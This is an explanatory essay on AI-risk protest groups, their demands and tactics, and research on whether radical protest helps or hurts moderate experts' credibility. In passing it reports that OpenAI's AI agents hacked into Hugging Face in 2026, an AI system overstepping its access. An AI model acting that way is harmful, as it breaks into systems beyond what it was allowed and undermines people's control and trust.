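# AI Protesters and the Credibility of AI Risk Warnings: Radical Flank Effects

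## AI protest groups and the radical flank effect

Since 2023 a handful of protest groups, chiefly in London and San Francisco, have campaigned against the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they think it could kill everyone. Researchers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Morgan recounts in *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, also acknowledged in 2023 that the extinction risk from AI is on a par with that from pandemics or nuclear war. Protesters who chain office doors shut therefore share a message with experts who brief legislators, and the protesters' conduct may affect how credible the experts seem.

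Campaigners choosing a tactic have to guess whether a protest will make people take warnings about AI catastrophe more or less seriously, and which people will react each way. Scientists whom activists have invited to speak, funders, and journalists deciding how to write the story have to make the same guess.

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands go well beyond those of its mainstream. Moderates are organisations or experts that share the broad concern but use conventional tactics and ask for less. The radical flank effect is the change that radicals cause in moderates' support, money or influence, and it is positive if moderates gain and negative if they lose. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, described both directions in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer. She said radicals can draw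 attention to a topic so that "all boats rise", or they can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if some of them turn violent.

The definition concerns what happens to the moderates, so a radical group can fail to achieve its own goals, and annoy nearly everyone, while producing a positive effect. The definition is also causal. It compares the moderates' position with the position they would have had without the radicals, which nobody observes. Volunteer numbers at PauseAI, a campaign network with branches in 17 countries, show how easily one can misjudge a protest's effect. According to a news feature that Formosa Deportiva carried in October 2026, weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's AI agents hacked into the website Hugging Face that summer. They reached 681 in the September week when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill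 us all. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week. Someone comparing sign-ups before and after the protests would conclude that the protests caused the surge, but the resignation probably explains it better.

### Four outcomes

"Taken seriously" covers four outcomes that can change independently. *Attention* to AI risk, or salience, is how much people notice the issue, whatever they think of it. *Liking* for the protesters is whether people approve of the group and its behavior. *Belief* in the risk is how probable a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. *Trust* in moderate experts and groups is largely a matter of credibility, or how competent and honest an audience judges a speaker to be on the subject.

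Belief and trust are the outcomes that directly show whether people find the warning credible. Attention matters because people must hear a warning before they can judge it, but someone may read about AI extinction every day and still think it is nonsense. Liking the protesters is a poor measure of belief or trust, because people can think a protester they dislike has a point, or admire the courage of one they consider deluded.

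Insulate Britain blocked major British roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the roadblocks, Transformer reports, but according to Social Change Lab's research they massively raised the profile of home insulation. Insulate Britain itself declared that its direct action had not achieved its goals. More moderate groups working on insulation then gained traction, and policy changed. If the protests caused those gains, this was a positive radical flank effect from an unpopular flank. However, British governments had other reasons to care about heating bills, so the protests may not have been the cause. The case is also a limited guide to AI protests because hardly anyone doubted that houses lose heat, while many people doubt that the danger from AI exists. AI protests could therefore affect whether people believe in the danger as well as how much attention it gets.

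The answer can also differ by audience. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer who opposes building a popular AI safety movement, argues that this strategy exposes reasonable organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". He worries about trust in moderates and the quality of the policy conversation, where a few hundred people may matter more than a national poll. Being unpopular among officials could ruin a policy institute, while a campaigner recruiting volunteers outside a railway station can live with it.

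### The groups

Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It took its name from an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called for a pause of at least six months, and more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed it. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI's *Legal Information* describes it as a Dutch charitable foundation, dating from February 2024, with an unpaid board and income from donations, merchandise and grants.

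A pause, in this debate, is a halt in training more powerful AI models, often conditional on rival developers halting too. PauseAI (2024) set out an ambitious version. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy, and this agency would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. Developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. Any of three features would put a model over the line:

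- more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model);
- more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic, used in training;
- capabilities that its developers expect to exceed those of GPT-4.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the proposal would have held general-purpose AI at roughly its level that spring. It exempts narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images. On its values page, PauseAI summarizes the demand as a global halt to frontier development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever find a way to make more powerful systems safe, in which case it wants the halt to be permanent.

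PauseAI combines this demand with strict rules of conduct. Its protest code requires each participant to promise to be nonviolent and to comply with all applicable laws. Besides a moral reason, the code gives a tactical one, that violence is the quickest way to undermine the message. PauseAI's values page tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy", because outsiders often dismiss their concerns as crazy already, and to emphasise how many of them have technical backgrounds. The ban on law-breaking is consistent with this view of what makes the group credible.

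PauseAI US is a separate organisation, led from Berkeley by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training. It holds protests and lobbies members of Congress. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session held to raise money in late 2024, Elmore said both were meant to show officials that countries can cooperate to "simply not build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks). She put salaries at $260,000 a year and events at no more than $15,000. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a grant of $200,000, which would not have covered those salaries. PauseAI's British branch had even less money, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that the parent body could fund it only until the middle of 2026. These are small sums for groups that hope to stop an industry, and gaining or losing a single donor affects them greatly.

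Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. Accounts agree that this caused the split but differ on whether the pair left or were expelled. According to Morgan, their shared enthusiasm led them to form a new group in 2024, but Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out". Reichstadter trusted illegal protest more than any other method and had long experience of it, including 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

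The new group, Stop AI, also asked for much more. It wants governments to ban AGI permanently, destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, and ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video entirely. It proposes a US agency whose members must believe that controlling a superhuman AI is impossible. It would eventually cap the training of any neural network at 10^12 operations. The proposal mistakenly likens this cap to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won a television quiz in 2011. Watson's figure is a speed, in operations per second, whereas the cap is a total, which an ordinary laptop can reach in seconds. Few members of the public would notice the mistake, but an AI engineer or a technical adviser to a legislator would, and the group's credibility depends partly on its competence.

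Stop AI practises disruptive nonviolence, meaning protest that obstructs or interrupts, often illegally, without injuring anyone. One of its organisers laid out the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). Members would sit down at the gate of OpenAI's office, submit to arrest, return on release, and repeat this until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The organiser hoped to cause OpenAI persistent trouble and draw public attention. In its proposal the group promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does.

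Neither of Stop AI's founders, Reichstadter and Kirchner, still belongs to the group. Morgan says Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while the group says it removed both men that year. Kirchner's departure followed an alleged assault on a colleague and preceded a reported threat against OpenAI staff. Under new leaders, the group has talked less about extinction alone and more about jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons. People asked about "Stop AI" in a poll or experiment are therefore judging a different organisation depending on when the study took place.

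Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, founded Stop the AI Race. When the group marched on three San Francisco companies in March 2026, it demanded only that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. The commitment would bind no company until all of them had made it. Robin Sloan wrote in *Stop AI march* that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but came because the objective was definite and someone could conceivably meet it. Sloan is only one marcher, but his account suggests that a vaguer or larger demand would have lost recruits like him. The group holds announced marches and rallies. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, passes on the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants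 come from AI safety circles and half from groups such as those opposing data centres.

Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the British group Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, and launched it publicly in January 2026. It calls for citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. By October it had about 300 members, most of them between 20 and 40. Its organisers told a reporter, in a feature carried by Formosa Deportiva, that an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry backs the group. Pull the Plug advocates direct action, and its members have shouted down a technology dinner and interrupted a conference. Some of them learned their methods in Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

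### Radical demands and radical tactics

The word "radical" can describe how much a group asks for or what its members are willing to do to get it. People often treat these as the same thing, but among AI protesters they do not always go together.

| Group | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | Far-reaching: a global halt with no end date | Conventional: lawful protest and lobbying |
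| Stop AI | Extreme: a permanent ban and destruction of existing models | Disruptive: blockades and planned arrests |
| Stop the AI Race | Conditional at first: each lab stops if all do | Conventional: marches and rallies |
| Pull the Plug | Procedural: citizens decide, with no outcome fixed in advance | Disruptive: interruption of industry events |

PauseAI is hard to classify as radical or moderate. It demands a treaty that would freeze the technology, which goes well beyond the testing and transparency rules that most policy institutes have worked for, but its tactics are about as moderate as a protest group's can be. Two studies could therefore report opposite "radical flank effects" from identical data if one classified groups by demands and the other by tactics.

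PauseAI also looks radical beside a policy institute, but beside Stop AI it is the moderate group with something to lose, and it behaves accordingly. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, calls tactics such as gluing oneself to roads "extremely counterproductive". He predicts a negative radical flank effect, in which such tactics would provoke a public backlash and let AI companies portray the movement as criminal. Yet in February 2026 PauseAI UK organised a London march together with Pull the Plug. It is doubtful that onlookers can tell such allies apart. Three of the groups have names that combine "AI" with "stop" or "pause", and Goldman found both PauseAI and Stop AI answering questions in April 2026 about an attack, although both had condemned it and neither counted the suspect as a member.

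A group's claims can be extreme even when its demand and tactics are not, and this too affects its credibility. In the press release for its 2024 sit-in, Stop AI put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99 per cent. A sympathetic reader of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* objected that only a fringe minority accepts that figure, even among people worried about AI, and that anyone who checked would write the group off as an "easily dismissible crank". Another reader doubted that many people check, and argued that climate groups had prospered despite going beyond the science on extinction. Neither reader had data. The second may well be right about the general public, but moderates depend on officials and journalists, who are more likely than most people to look up what experts think.

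The mainstream against which a radical flank is measured has also moved. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced support for banning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute also released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll deserves some caution because it came from an advocate, but the signatories were not fringe figures. In July 2026 The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that chief executives of AI companies were among those asking. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Women's March as partners, alongside Stop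 the AI Race, in a walkout on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now".

The Future of Life Institute published the call for a prohibition and also funds PauseAI, so parts of the mainstream and of the protest movement share a funder. This makes it harder for mainstream groups to disown the protesters and for analysts to treat the two as independent.

The groups have responded to the shift differently. By November 2026 Stop the AI Race had gone from asking for a conditional promise to asking Washington and Beijing for a treaty banning superintelligence, as Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026) reports. PauseAI's demand has hardly changed. That same month its British branch led hundreds of people through London to call for a pause in advanced AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. It had held a similar march in February. Nurses' unions and company executives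 now hold positions fairly close to the demand that put PauseAI on the radical flank in 2023, though few of them would sign the treaty PauseAI drafted.

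## How protest can raise or lower belief in a warning

Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction by waiting for the outcome, so people judge it partly by the conduct of those who make it. Protest can help a warning by drawing attention to it, by making moderates look reasonable in comparison, by pushing officials to bargain with moderates, or by showing that the protesters mean what they say. It can hurt the warning if people stop identifying with the protesters, stop distinguishing moderates from radicals, or attribute the warning to temperament or ideology. Several of these effects can occur at once, and some would change moderates' influence without changing anyone's belief in the danger.

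### Salience

A protest gives journalists an event to report, and their reports bring the warning to people who had never heard it, some of whom then consider it. In *When Costs are Benefits*, a study of protesters who deliberately seek suffering, Biggs (2014) treats attention as the first requirement for influencing people with no stake in a dispute. In 1930, Indian protesters marched on the salt works at Dharasana and let police club them without raising an arm. Only one foreign journalist was there, but more than 1,300 newspapers published his account.

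Opponents can limit news coverage of a protest by avoiding confrontation. The police chief of Albany, Georgia, arrested civil rights marchers politely, and Martin Luther King concluded that the movement there died away for lack of a true confrontation. AI companies can likewise ignore protesters outside their offices. Hunger strikes are harder to keep out of the news this way because the strikers impose the hardship on themselves.

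Attention from a protest can raise belief in a warning only if the coverage includes the reasons for the warning. Someone who reads about chained doors and arrests may learn that the protesters exist but not why AI might be dangerous. To test whether attention raises belief, a researcher could check whether more people name AI catastrophe as a worry, without prompting, in places where the local press covered a protest than in places where it didn't. A jump in online searches for the group's name would be weaker evidence, since it might reflect only curiosity about the group.

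Protests probably draw less new attention to a warning once it is widely known. In early 2023 many people had never heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction, but by autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a march could draw less new attention to it. A protest that makes believers look foolish also does more damage the more people hear of it.

### Contrast

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes how an unpopular radical group might help a moderate one. People compare the moderate group with the radicals, so it looks less extreme than it would alone. Since most people think of themselves as reasonable, they identify more with a group that seems reasonable, meaning that they feel its members are like them and on their side. That leads them to support it more. The researchers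 found this pattern in two online experiments, one on animal rights groups and the other on climate groups.

This contrast works only if the observer knows about both groups. A passer-by who sees a blockade at OpenAI but has never heard of any AI policy institute has nobody to compare the blockaders with. To test for contrast, researchers could give everyone the same description of an institute but have only some of them read about a blockade just before they rate the institute. Contrast would lead those people to rate it as less radical than the others do.

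Contrast changes how extreme the moderates seem, which is different from whether people believe their warning. A voter may decide that the institute is the sensible wing of the movement and still think the movement is worried about nothing. Contrast might affect belief if it applied to claims as well as conduct. An expert's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction could sound measured beside Stop AI's estimate of more than 99 per cent. This is a guess, though. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics produced the contrast but radical agendas mostly did not, and they did not vary how probable the groups said a disaster was.

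### Bargaining

Officials can also give moderates more influence without finding them any more convincing. Suppose radicals cause problems such as blocked entrances, court cases and bad publicity. Officials want the problems to stop but do not want to reward the people causing them, so they offer the moderates meetings or concessions and hope the radicals lose support.

This is indirect coercion, which Biggs distinguishes sharply from communication. Striking workers put pressure on an employer by halting production. They would accept a rich sympathiser's offer to replace their lost wages, because the pressure doesn't depend on their own hardship. A hunger striker could not accept an equivalent offer, because the hardship is what conveys the message. Biggs thinks that coercion played a crucial part in winning both Indian independence and civil rights, for example through boycotts of white-owned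 businesses, and that suffering alone did not win either.

Officials bargain with moderates only if protest causes enough trouble for them to care about and they believe a deal would reduce it. AI protest meets neither condition well. A few people sitting at an office gate disrupt OpenAI very little, and no policy institute can call off Stop AI, which is unlikely to stop protesting because Congress has passed a law on testing. If officials did bargain, they would probably meet with moderates soon after a disruption without changing their own view of the risk. Researchers could look for this pattern in diaries and later interviews, but opinion polls would not reveal it.

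### Costly signals and credibility-enhancing displays

A costly signal is an act that gives others information because someone who did not mean it would find it too burdensome. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. Any job applicant can promise to work hard, but a demanding degree takes more effort for a lazy applicant than for a diligent one, so the degree gives an employer some evidence of diligence. However demanding an act is, it works as a signal only if it is worth doing for a sincere person and not for a pretender.

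Biggs applies this reasoning to protest leaders, whom followers may suspect of seeking power or money. An opportunist takes part only when the private rewards outweigh the personal sacrifice, so a leader who clearly gives up more than he gains is unlikely to be one. In 1918, locked-out textile workers in Ahmedabad complained that Gandhi came and went by car and ate elegant food while they suffered. The next day he gave up food and the car.

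The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a related theory of credibility-enhancing displays in 2009. Signalling theory explains how an observer learns a hidden fact about the sender, while Henrich's theory was meant to explain how people come to adopt someone else's belief. In his standard example, one person tells another that a mushroom is safe to eat. The listener has little reason to trust the words, because a liar could say them too. But eating the mushroom is harmless if the claim is true and could be fatal if it is false, so if the speaker eats it, the listener infers that the speaker really thinks it is safe and becomes more willing to think so too.

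Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested the theory in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, using a campaign for home solar panels in Connecticut. Each town had a volunteer organiser, and organisers who installed panels through the scheme recruited more neighbours than those who did not. Keener organisers might have been more likely both to buy panels and to recruit well, so the researchers also compared organisers by whether their roofs suited solar panels, which has little to do with keenness. The effect remained.

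They then ran an online experiment with 200 people. Participants who read that the organiser had installed panels rated their own likelihood of doing so at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 among those who read that he had not. Participants' impressions of the organiser's beliefs about the benefits statistically accounted for nearly all of this difference. Installing panels himself seems to have worked by showing participants what he believed.

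A hunger strike against AI differs from eating the mushroom because the hunger striker goes just as hungry whether AI is dangerous or harmless, while the person who eats the mushroom risks his health on the claim in dispute. The strike is evidence that the striker cares a great deal about stopping AI, but an observer still has to decide whether the striker is right.

The civil rights movement faced less of this difficulty. Biggs describes how Americans outside the South had to weigh black Southerners' claims of deprivation against white Southerners' claims that integration would burden them. Words alone were weak evidence for either claim. When people accepted assault and jail in order to eat at a lunch counter, they gave credible evidence of how badly segregation weighed on them, a question on which they were the best authorities. AI protesters' sacrifices are also evidence of what they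 themselves think and feel, but the dispute is about what future machines will do.

Personal rewards can also weaken the signal. If a fast brings fame or followers, someone might do it without believing the message. *Virtue Discounting* reports that observers give people less credit for good deeds done in public because they suspect a wish for reputation. Observers may also infer that the person wants to set an example for others, which improves their opinion. Protesters have to act in public, so they depend on the audience inferring the second motive.

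### From sincerity to truth: an example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much proof of sincerity can raise belief in a threat. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the threat from AI is real, and sees a protester warning about it. The observer thinks the probability that the protester is sincere, meaning that they believe their own warning, is 0.6 if the threat is real and 0.4 if it is not, since people can honestly believe in dangers that do not exist. A sincere protester goes on hunger strike with probability 0.02 and an insincere one with probability 0.0005. The calculation assumes that whether the threat is real affects the chance of a hunger strike only through what the protester believes.

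The protester now fasts, and the observer updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

1. Before the fast, the probability that the protester is sincere is (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.42.
2. The probability of a sincere fast is 0.42 × 0.02 = 0.0084, and that of an insincere fast is 0.58 × 0.0005 = 0.00029. Together they make 0.00869.
3. After the fast, the probability of sincerity is 0.0084 / 0.00869, or about 97 per cent.
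4. If the threat is real, the probability of a fast is (0.6 × 0.02) + (0.4 × 0.0005) = 0.0122. If it is not, the probability is (0.4 × 0.02) + (0.6 × 0.0005) = 0.0083.
5. After the fast, the probability that the threat is real is (0.1 × 0.0122) / 0.00869, or about 14 per cent.

The observer has gone from doubting the protester's sincerity to being nearly sure of it, but belief in the threat has risen by only four percentage points. A fast is 40 times as likely from a sincere protester as from an insincere one, but only about 1.5 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. A longer or more dangerous fast would add almost nothing, because even certainty about the protester's sincerity would raise belief in the threat only to 0.06 / 0.42, or 14.3 per cent.

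More people fasting would strengthen the evidence only to the extent that they had reached their beliefs independently. In theory, ten independent fasts of this kind would raise the observer's belief in the warning from 10 per cent to about 84 per cent. But protesters recruit their friends and read the same authors, so ten members of one group may provide little more evidence than one.

The result changes if the person fasting is a relevant expert, such as a researcher who has spent years testing advanced models, because an expert is less likely to keep believing in a danger that does not exist. Suppose the chance that the expert sincerely believes in the threat is still 0.6 if the threat is real but only 0.1 if it is not, with everything else the same.

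| Invented figures | Ordinary protester | Relevant expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sincere belief if the threat is real | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of sincere belief if it is not | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Belief in sincerity, before and after the fast | 42% → 97% | 15% → 88% |
| Belief in the threat, before and after the fast | 10% → 14% | 10% → 36% |
| Belief in the threat if sincerity were certain | 14% | 40% |

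The expert's fast leaves slightly more doubt about sincerity but moves belief in the threat more than six times as far. It is useful only while people doubt that the expert is sincere. An observer who already believed she was sincere would put the probability of the threat at 40 per cent before the fast began. Experts with a reputation for candour therefore gain little credibility from fasting, and they risk some of the adverse reactions described below.

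Real audiences may not reason this way. Henrich theorizes that people copy the beliefs of those who display them convincingly, so a protest could lead some observers to believe a warning more strongly than the evidence warrants. An observer who already thinks activists are usually wrong could instead come to believe it less.

### Predicting extinction and living normally

Critics also argue that people who warn that AI will kill everyone cannot really believe it, because they still save for retirement and go on holiday. The theory of credibility-enhancing displays gives this argument some support, since it predicts that people will find a teaching less convincing when its teachers act against it. Researchers have looked for this effect in religion. *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*, for instance, examines whether such displays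 and the perceived extent of child abuse by clergy play a part in commitment to Catholic beliefs.

The charge is strong only if most sincere believers would do what the accused person has not done. In the invented example, just 2 per cent of sincere believers fast, so learning that someone is *not* fasting lowers the probability of sincerity only from 42 per cent to 41.5. Keeping a pension is also weak evidence of insincerity. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent has, by their own estimate, a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it and may well need the money, and no private precaution would protect them from extinction anyway. Building the technology while warning that it could kill everyone is harder to explain, but it doesn't prove insincerity, because an employee may think that someone less careful would otherwise do the job.

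Kraft-Todd and colleagues also found that advocates can persuade people even when their conduct is inconsistent with their advice. In another experiment, a solar organiser who had privately praised the panels but not installed them was far more persuasive than one who had installed them but privately doubted their benefits. Participants' likelihood of installing panels was about 4.9 with the first organiser and 2.5 with the second. An AI researcher accused of living too normally might therefore respond more persuasively by showing private emails that express the same fear than by making a public sacrifice. However, solar panels are a purchase with a known payback, and it may be harder to persuade people of a disputed forecast of catastrophe with either kind of evidence.

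### Lost identification

Protest can also make people identify less with the protesters. For example, a commuter stuck behind a blockade may decide that people like her do not behave this way, feel less on the protesters' side, and become less willing to support their cause. In six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest actions reduced identification with the protesters' causes. Extreme actions were those that people saw as harmful, highly disruptive or both. Feinberg and Willer also worked on the contrast experiments. Both sets of findings can be true, because a blockade may reduce sympathy for the blockaders and still make a separate, quieter group more attractive.

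The loss can affect belief indirectly, by changing whether people think they have seen a sacrifice. Biggs argues that observers recognise a sacrifice more readily when they identify with the person making it or already think the cause legitimate. In 1965 a white woman in Selma, Alabama, wrote to the president claiming that black leaders had bombed their own homes and churches and blamed white Southerners. A hunger striker's opponents may decide that the striker is eating in secret. The people protesters most need to persuade are therefore among the most likely to dismiss their sacrifice.

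A study could test whether people doubt a warning because they stop identifying with the protesters. It would ask people, before and after a disruptive protest, how similar they feel to the protesters and how likely they think the danger is. If belief in the danger fell mainly among people who had stopped identifying with the protesters, lost identification would be a plausible cause. If people felt less similar to the protesters but believed in the danger as much as before, the protest would have made the protesters unpopular without discrediting the warning.

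### Guilt by association

Psychologists use the term "assimilation" for the opposite of contrast. An observer forms an impression of the radicals, associates it with a broad label such as "people who think AI will kill us", and applies it to the next person who fits the label. A moderate expert then seems more extreme than she would have without the radicals. Unlike lost identification, which begins with the protesters, assimilation harms someone who took no part in the protest.

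Assimilation requires a category that includes both groups, and the AI extinction warning provides one. An institute that wants safety tests and a group that wants existing models destroyed disagree about policy, but both may say that AI could end humanity. If observers find that claim strange, the institute's politeness will not distinguish it from the other group.

A movement's opponents can strengthen the association by persuading the public that its factions are one group or close allies. Simpson and colleagues expect this to shrink the contrast effect and possibly reverse it, and they note that it can happen whether or not the claim is accurate. A sign of reversal would be that people rate the same description of a moderate group as more radical after hearing about the radicals, especially if they cannot say which group did what.

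### Temperament and ideology

Observers may also decide that someone fasts or goes to jail over AI for reasons unrelated to it, such as being anxious by nature, enjoying confrontation, hating technology companies or wanting to belong to something. If that explanation seems sufficient, the protest gives them little reason to think the danger is real. Biggs points out that observers have dismissed even protesters who died for a cause as deranged or duped by an organisation.

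An observer can draw this inference without accusing the protester of lying, and may fully accept that the belief is sincere. In the worked example, the observer decides that a person of this type would hold the belief whether or not the threat existed. If the chance of sincere belief were 0.5 in both cases, the fast would still be almost complete proof of sincerity, but the observer's belief in the threat would stay at 10 per cent.

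A protester's history affects how plausible such explanations are. Guido Reichstadter's bridge protest and the climate activism of some Pull the Plug members suggest courage and experience. They also suggest that these people might protest about many things, which makes their choice to protest about AI weaker evidence of its risks. A protest by an engineer who had never attended a demonstration and had a good salary to lose would be harder to explain away. If observers reason this way, the same protest should raise belief more when they learn that the participants had no history of activism and had once been optimistic about AI than when they learn that the participants already opposed the industry on other grounds.

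### When contrast should beat association

Radical protest could make moderates look either better or worse, and the outcome should depend mainly on whether the audience can tell the groups apart. People who know that Stop AI blocks gates and that a policy institute drafts testing rules can compare the two, but those who have heard only that "AI protesters" blocked a gate will not distinguish between them. The groups' similar names and joint marches make that confusion likely. Legislators' staff and specialist reporters deal with the groups separately, so they are more likely than the general public to see a contrast. But they can also notice ties between moderates and protesters that the public never sees, such as a shared funder.

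Timing may matter too. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their participants read about both groups in quick succession, which may have encouraged them to compare the two. With a longer gap, they suggest, an impression of the radicals might affect how people later judge the moderates. Outside a laboratory, the gap is often long. A voter might see a blockade on the news in March and hear an institute's director on the radio in June. By then, she might remember that people worried about AI chained doors shut, but not which group did it.

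Moderates can make themselves easier to distinguish by saying plainly that they reject the radicals' tactics, and the same researchers expect this to strengthen contrast. PauseAI, for example, can point to its ban on law-breaking. If a moderate group marches beside the radicals, or stays silent when a reporter asks about them, the audience has to judge for itself how the groups differ, and AI companies have good reason to group them together.

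## What experiments on radical and moderate groups found

To test whether people compare moderates with radicals or lump them together, researchers can randomly assign some people to read about a blockade and others to read about a march. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so any difference in their answers probably comes from what they read. This makes the results easier to interpret than PauseAI's surge in sign-ups. Most such experiments are about animal rights or climate groups, and none of those described here is about AI.

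### Support for moderate groups

For their animal rights experiment, Simpson and colleagues recruited 1,116 people from an online panel, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Participants first read about a group whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied separately. The group wanted either to improve factory farms and reduce meat-eating, or to end all human consumption of animals. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or they blocked traffic and the entrances to meat producers' offices, doused streets and delivery trucks with the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

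Everyone then read the same description of People Against Cruelty to Animals, whose supporters sang, chanted and listened to speeches outside factory farms. On a seven-point scale, support for this moderate group averaged 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the others.

The climate experiment had 1,656 participants, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Participants read about a moderate group that lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully, and about a second group whose goals and tactics varied. The second group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its activists either marched and taught, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at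 employees' cars. Support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 on a 100-point scale when the second group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it used moderate ones. Participants who read about radical tactics were also more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions (53.1 compared with 48.9).

The gain in support for the moderates was small in both experiments, with a Cohen's d of about 0.14. Researchers often use Cohen's d to compare results on different scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). A d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would have about a 54 per cent chance of supporting the moderates more than a randomly chosen person who had not, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

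Average support for the moderates in each version of the experiments complicates the researchers' conclusion that tactics mattered and agendas did not.

| What participants read about the other group | Support for the animal rights moderates (7-point scale) | Support for the climate moderates (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
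| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

In the animal rights experiment, another group's radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points if that group had a moderate agenda, but by only 0.05 if its agenda was radical. In the climate experiment, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points. The difference between the gains could be due to chance in both experiments, especially the climate one. If it is real, a group with extreme demands helps moderates little more by also using extreme tactics.

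The climate experiment also showed a possible sign of guilt by association. Participants who read about radical tactics thought that other people supported the moderates more. When the researchers controlled for this impression, the remaining effect of radical tactics on participants' own support for the moderates was negative. They took this as evidence that participants partly associated the moderates with the radicals, although other effects outweighed the association. The evidence is weak because people may assume that others share their own opinion of a group.

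Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, tested much the same idea before Simpson and colleagues had published. In their British experiment, 485 people read an invented news article about protests against a university's decision to offer less sustainable food at its events. It described two groups, PlanetVeg and SuperGreens, and came in three versions:

- In the nonviolent version, both groups demonstrated peacefully. PlanetVeg also emailed staff and students, and SuperGreens handed out a petition.
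- In the radical-flank version, PlanetVeg did the same as before, but SuperGreens harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard.
- In the violent version, SuperGreens behaved just as badly and PlanetVeg occupied the canteen and harassed anyone eating meat.

The researchers asked, among other things, whether participants would join each group's protests. Support for a peaceful PlanetVeg averaged 4.12 out of 7 when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when SuperGreens was also peaceful. This effect (d = 0.50) was more than three times the size of the one Simpson and colleagues found. Participants also identified more with PlanetVeg when SuperGreens was violent (d = 0.31). However, they rated PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme in that condition (2.32 vs. 2.08). This does not fit the theory that moderates gain support because they look less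 radical beside a more extreme group.

The American experiment by Dasch and colleagues had 455 participants and concerned a campaign to ban fracking in one county. The moderate group demonstrated, wore protest T-shirts to the mayor's speech and hung banners outside fracking companies. In the radical-flank version, the other group held a demonstration that became a riot, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the moderates rose from 3.56 to 3.83 (d = 0.16), but the difference could be due to chance. The gain was clearer among participants with strong environmental sympathies, but the test of whether they reacted differently from the other participants was inconclusive.

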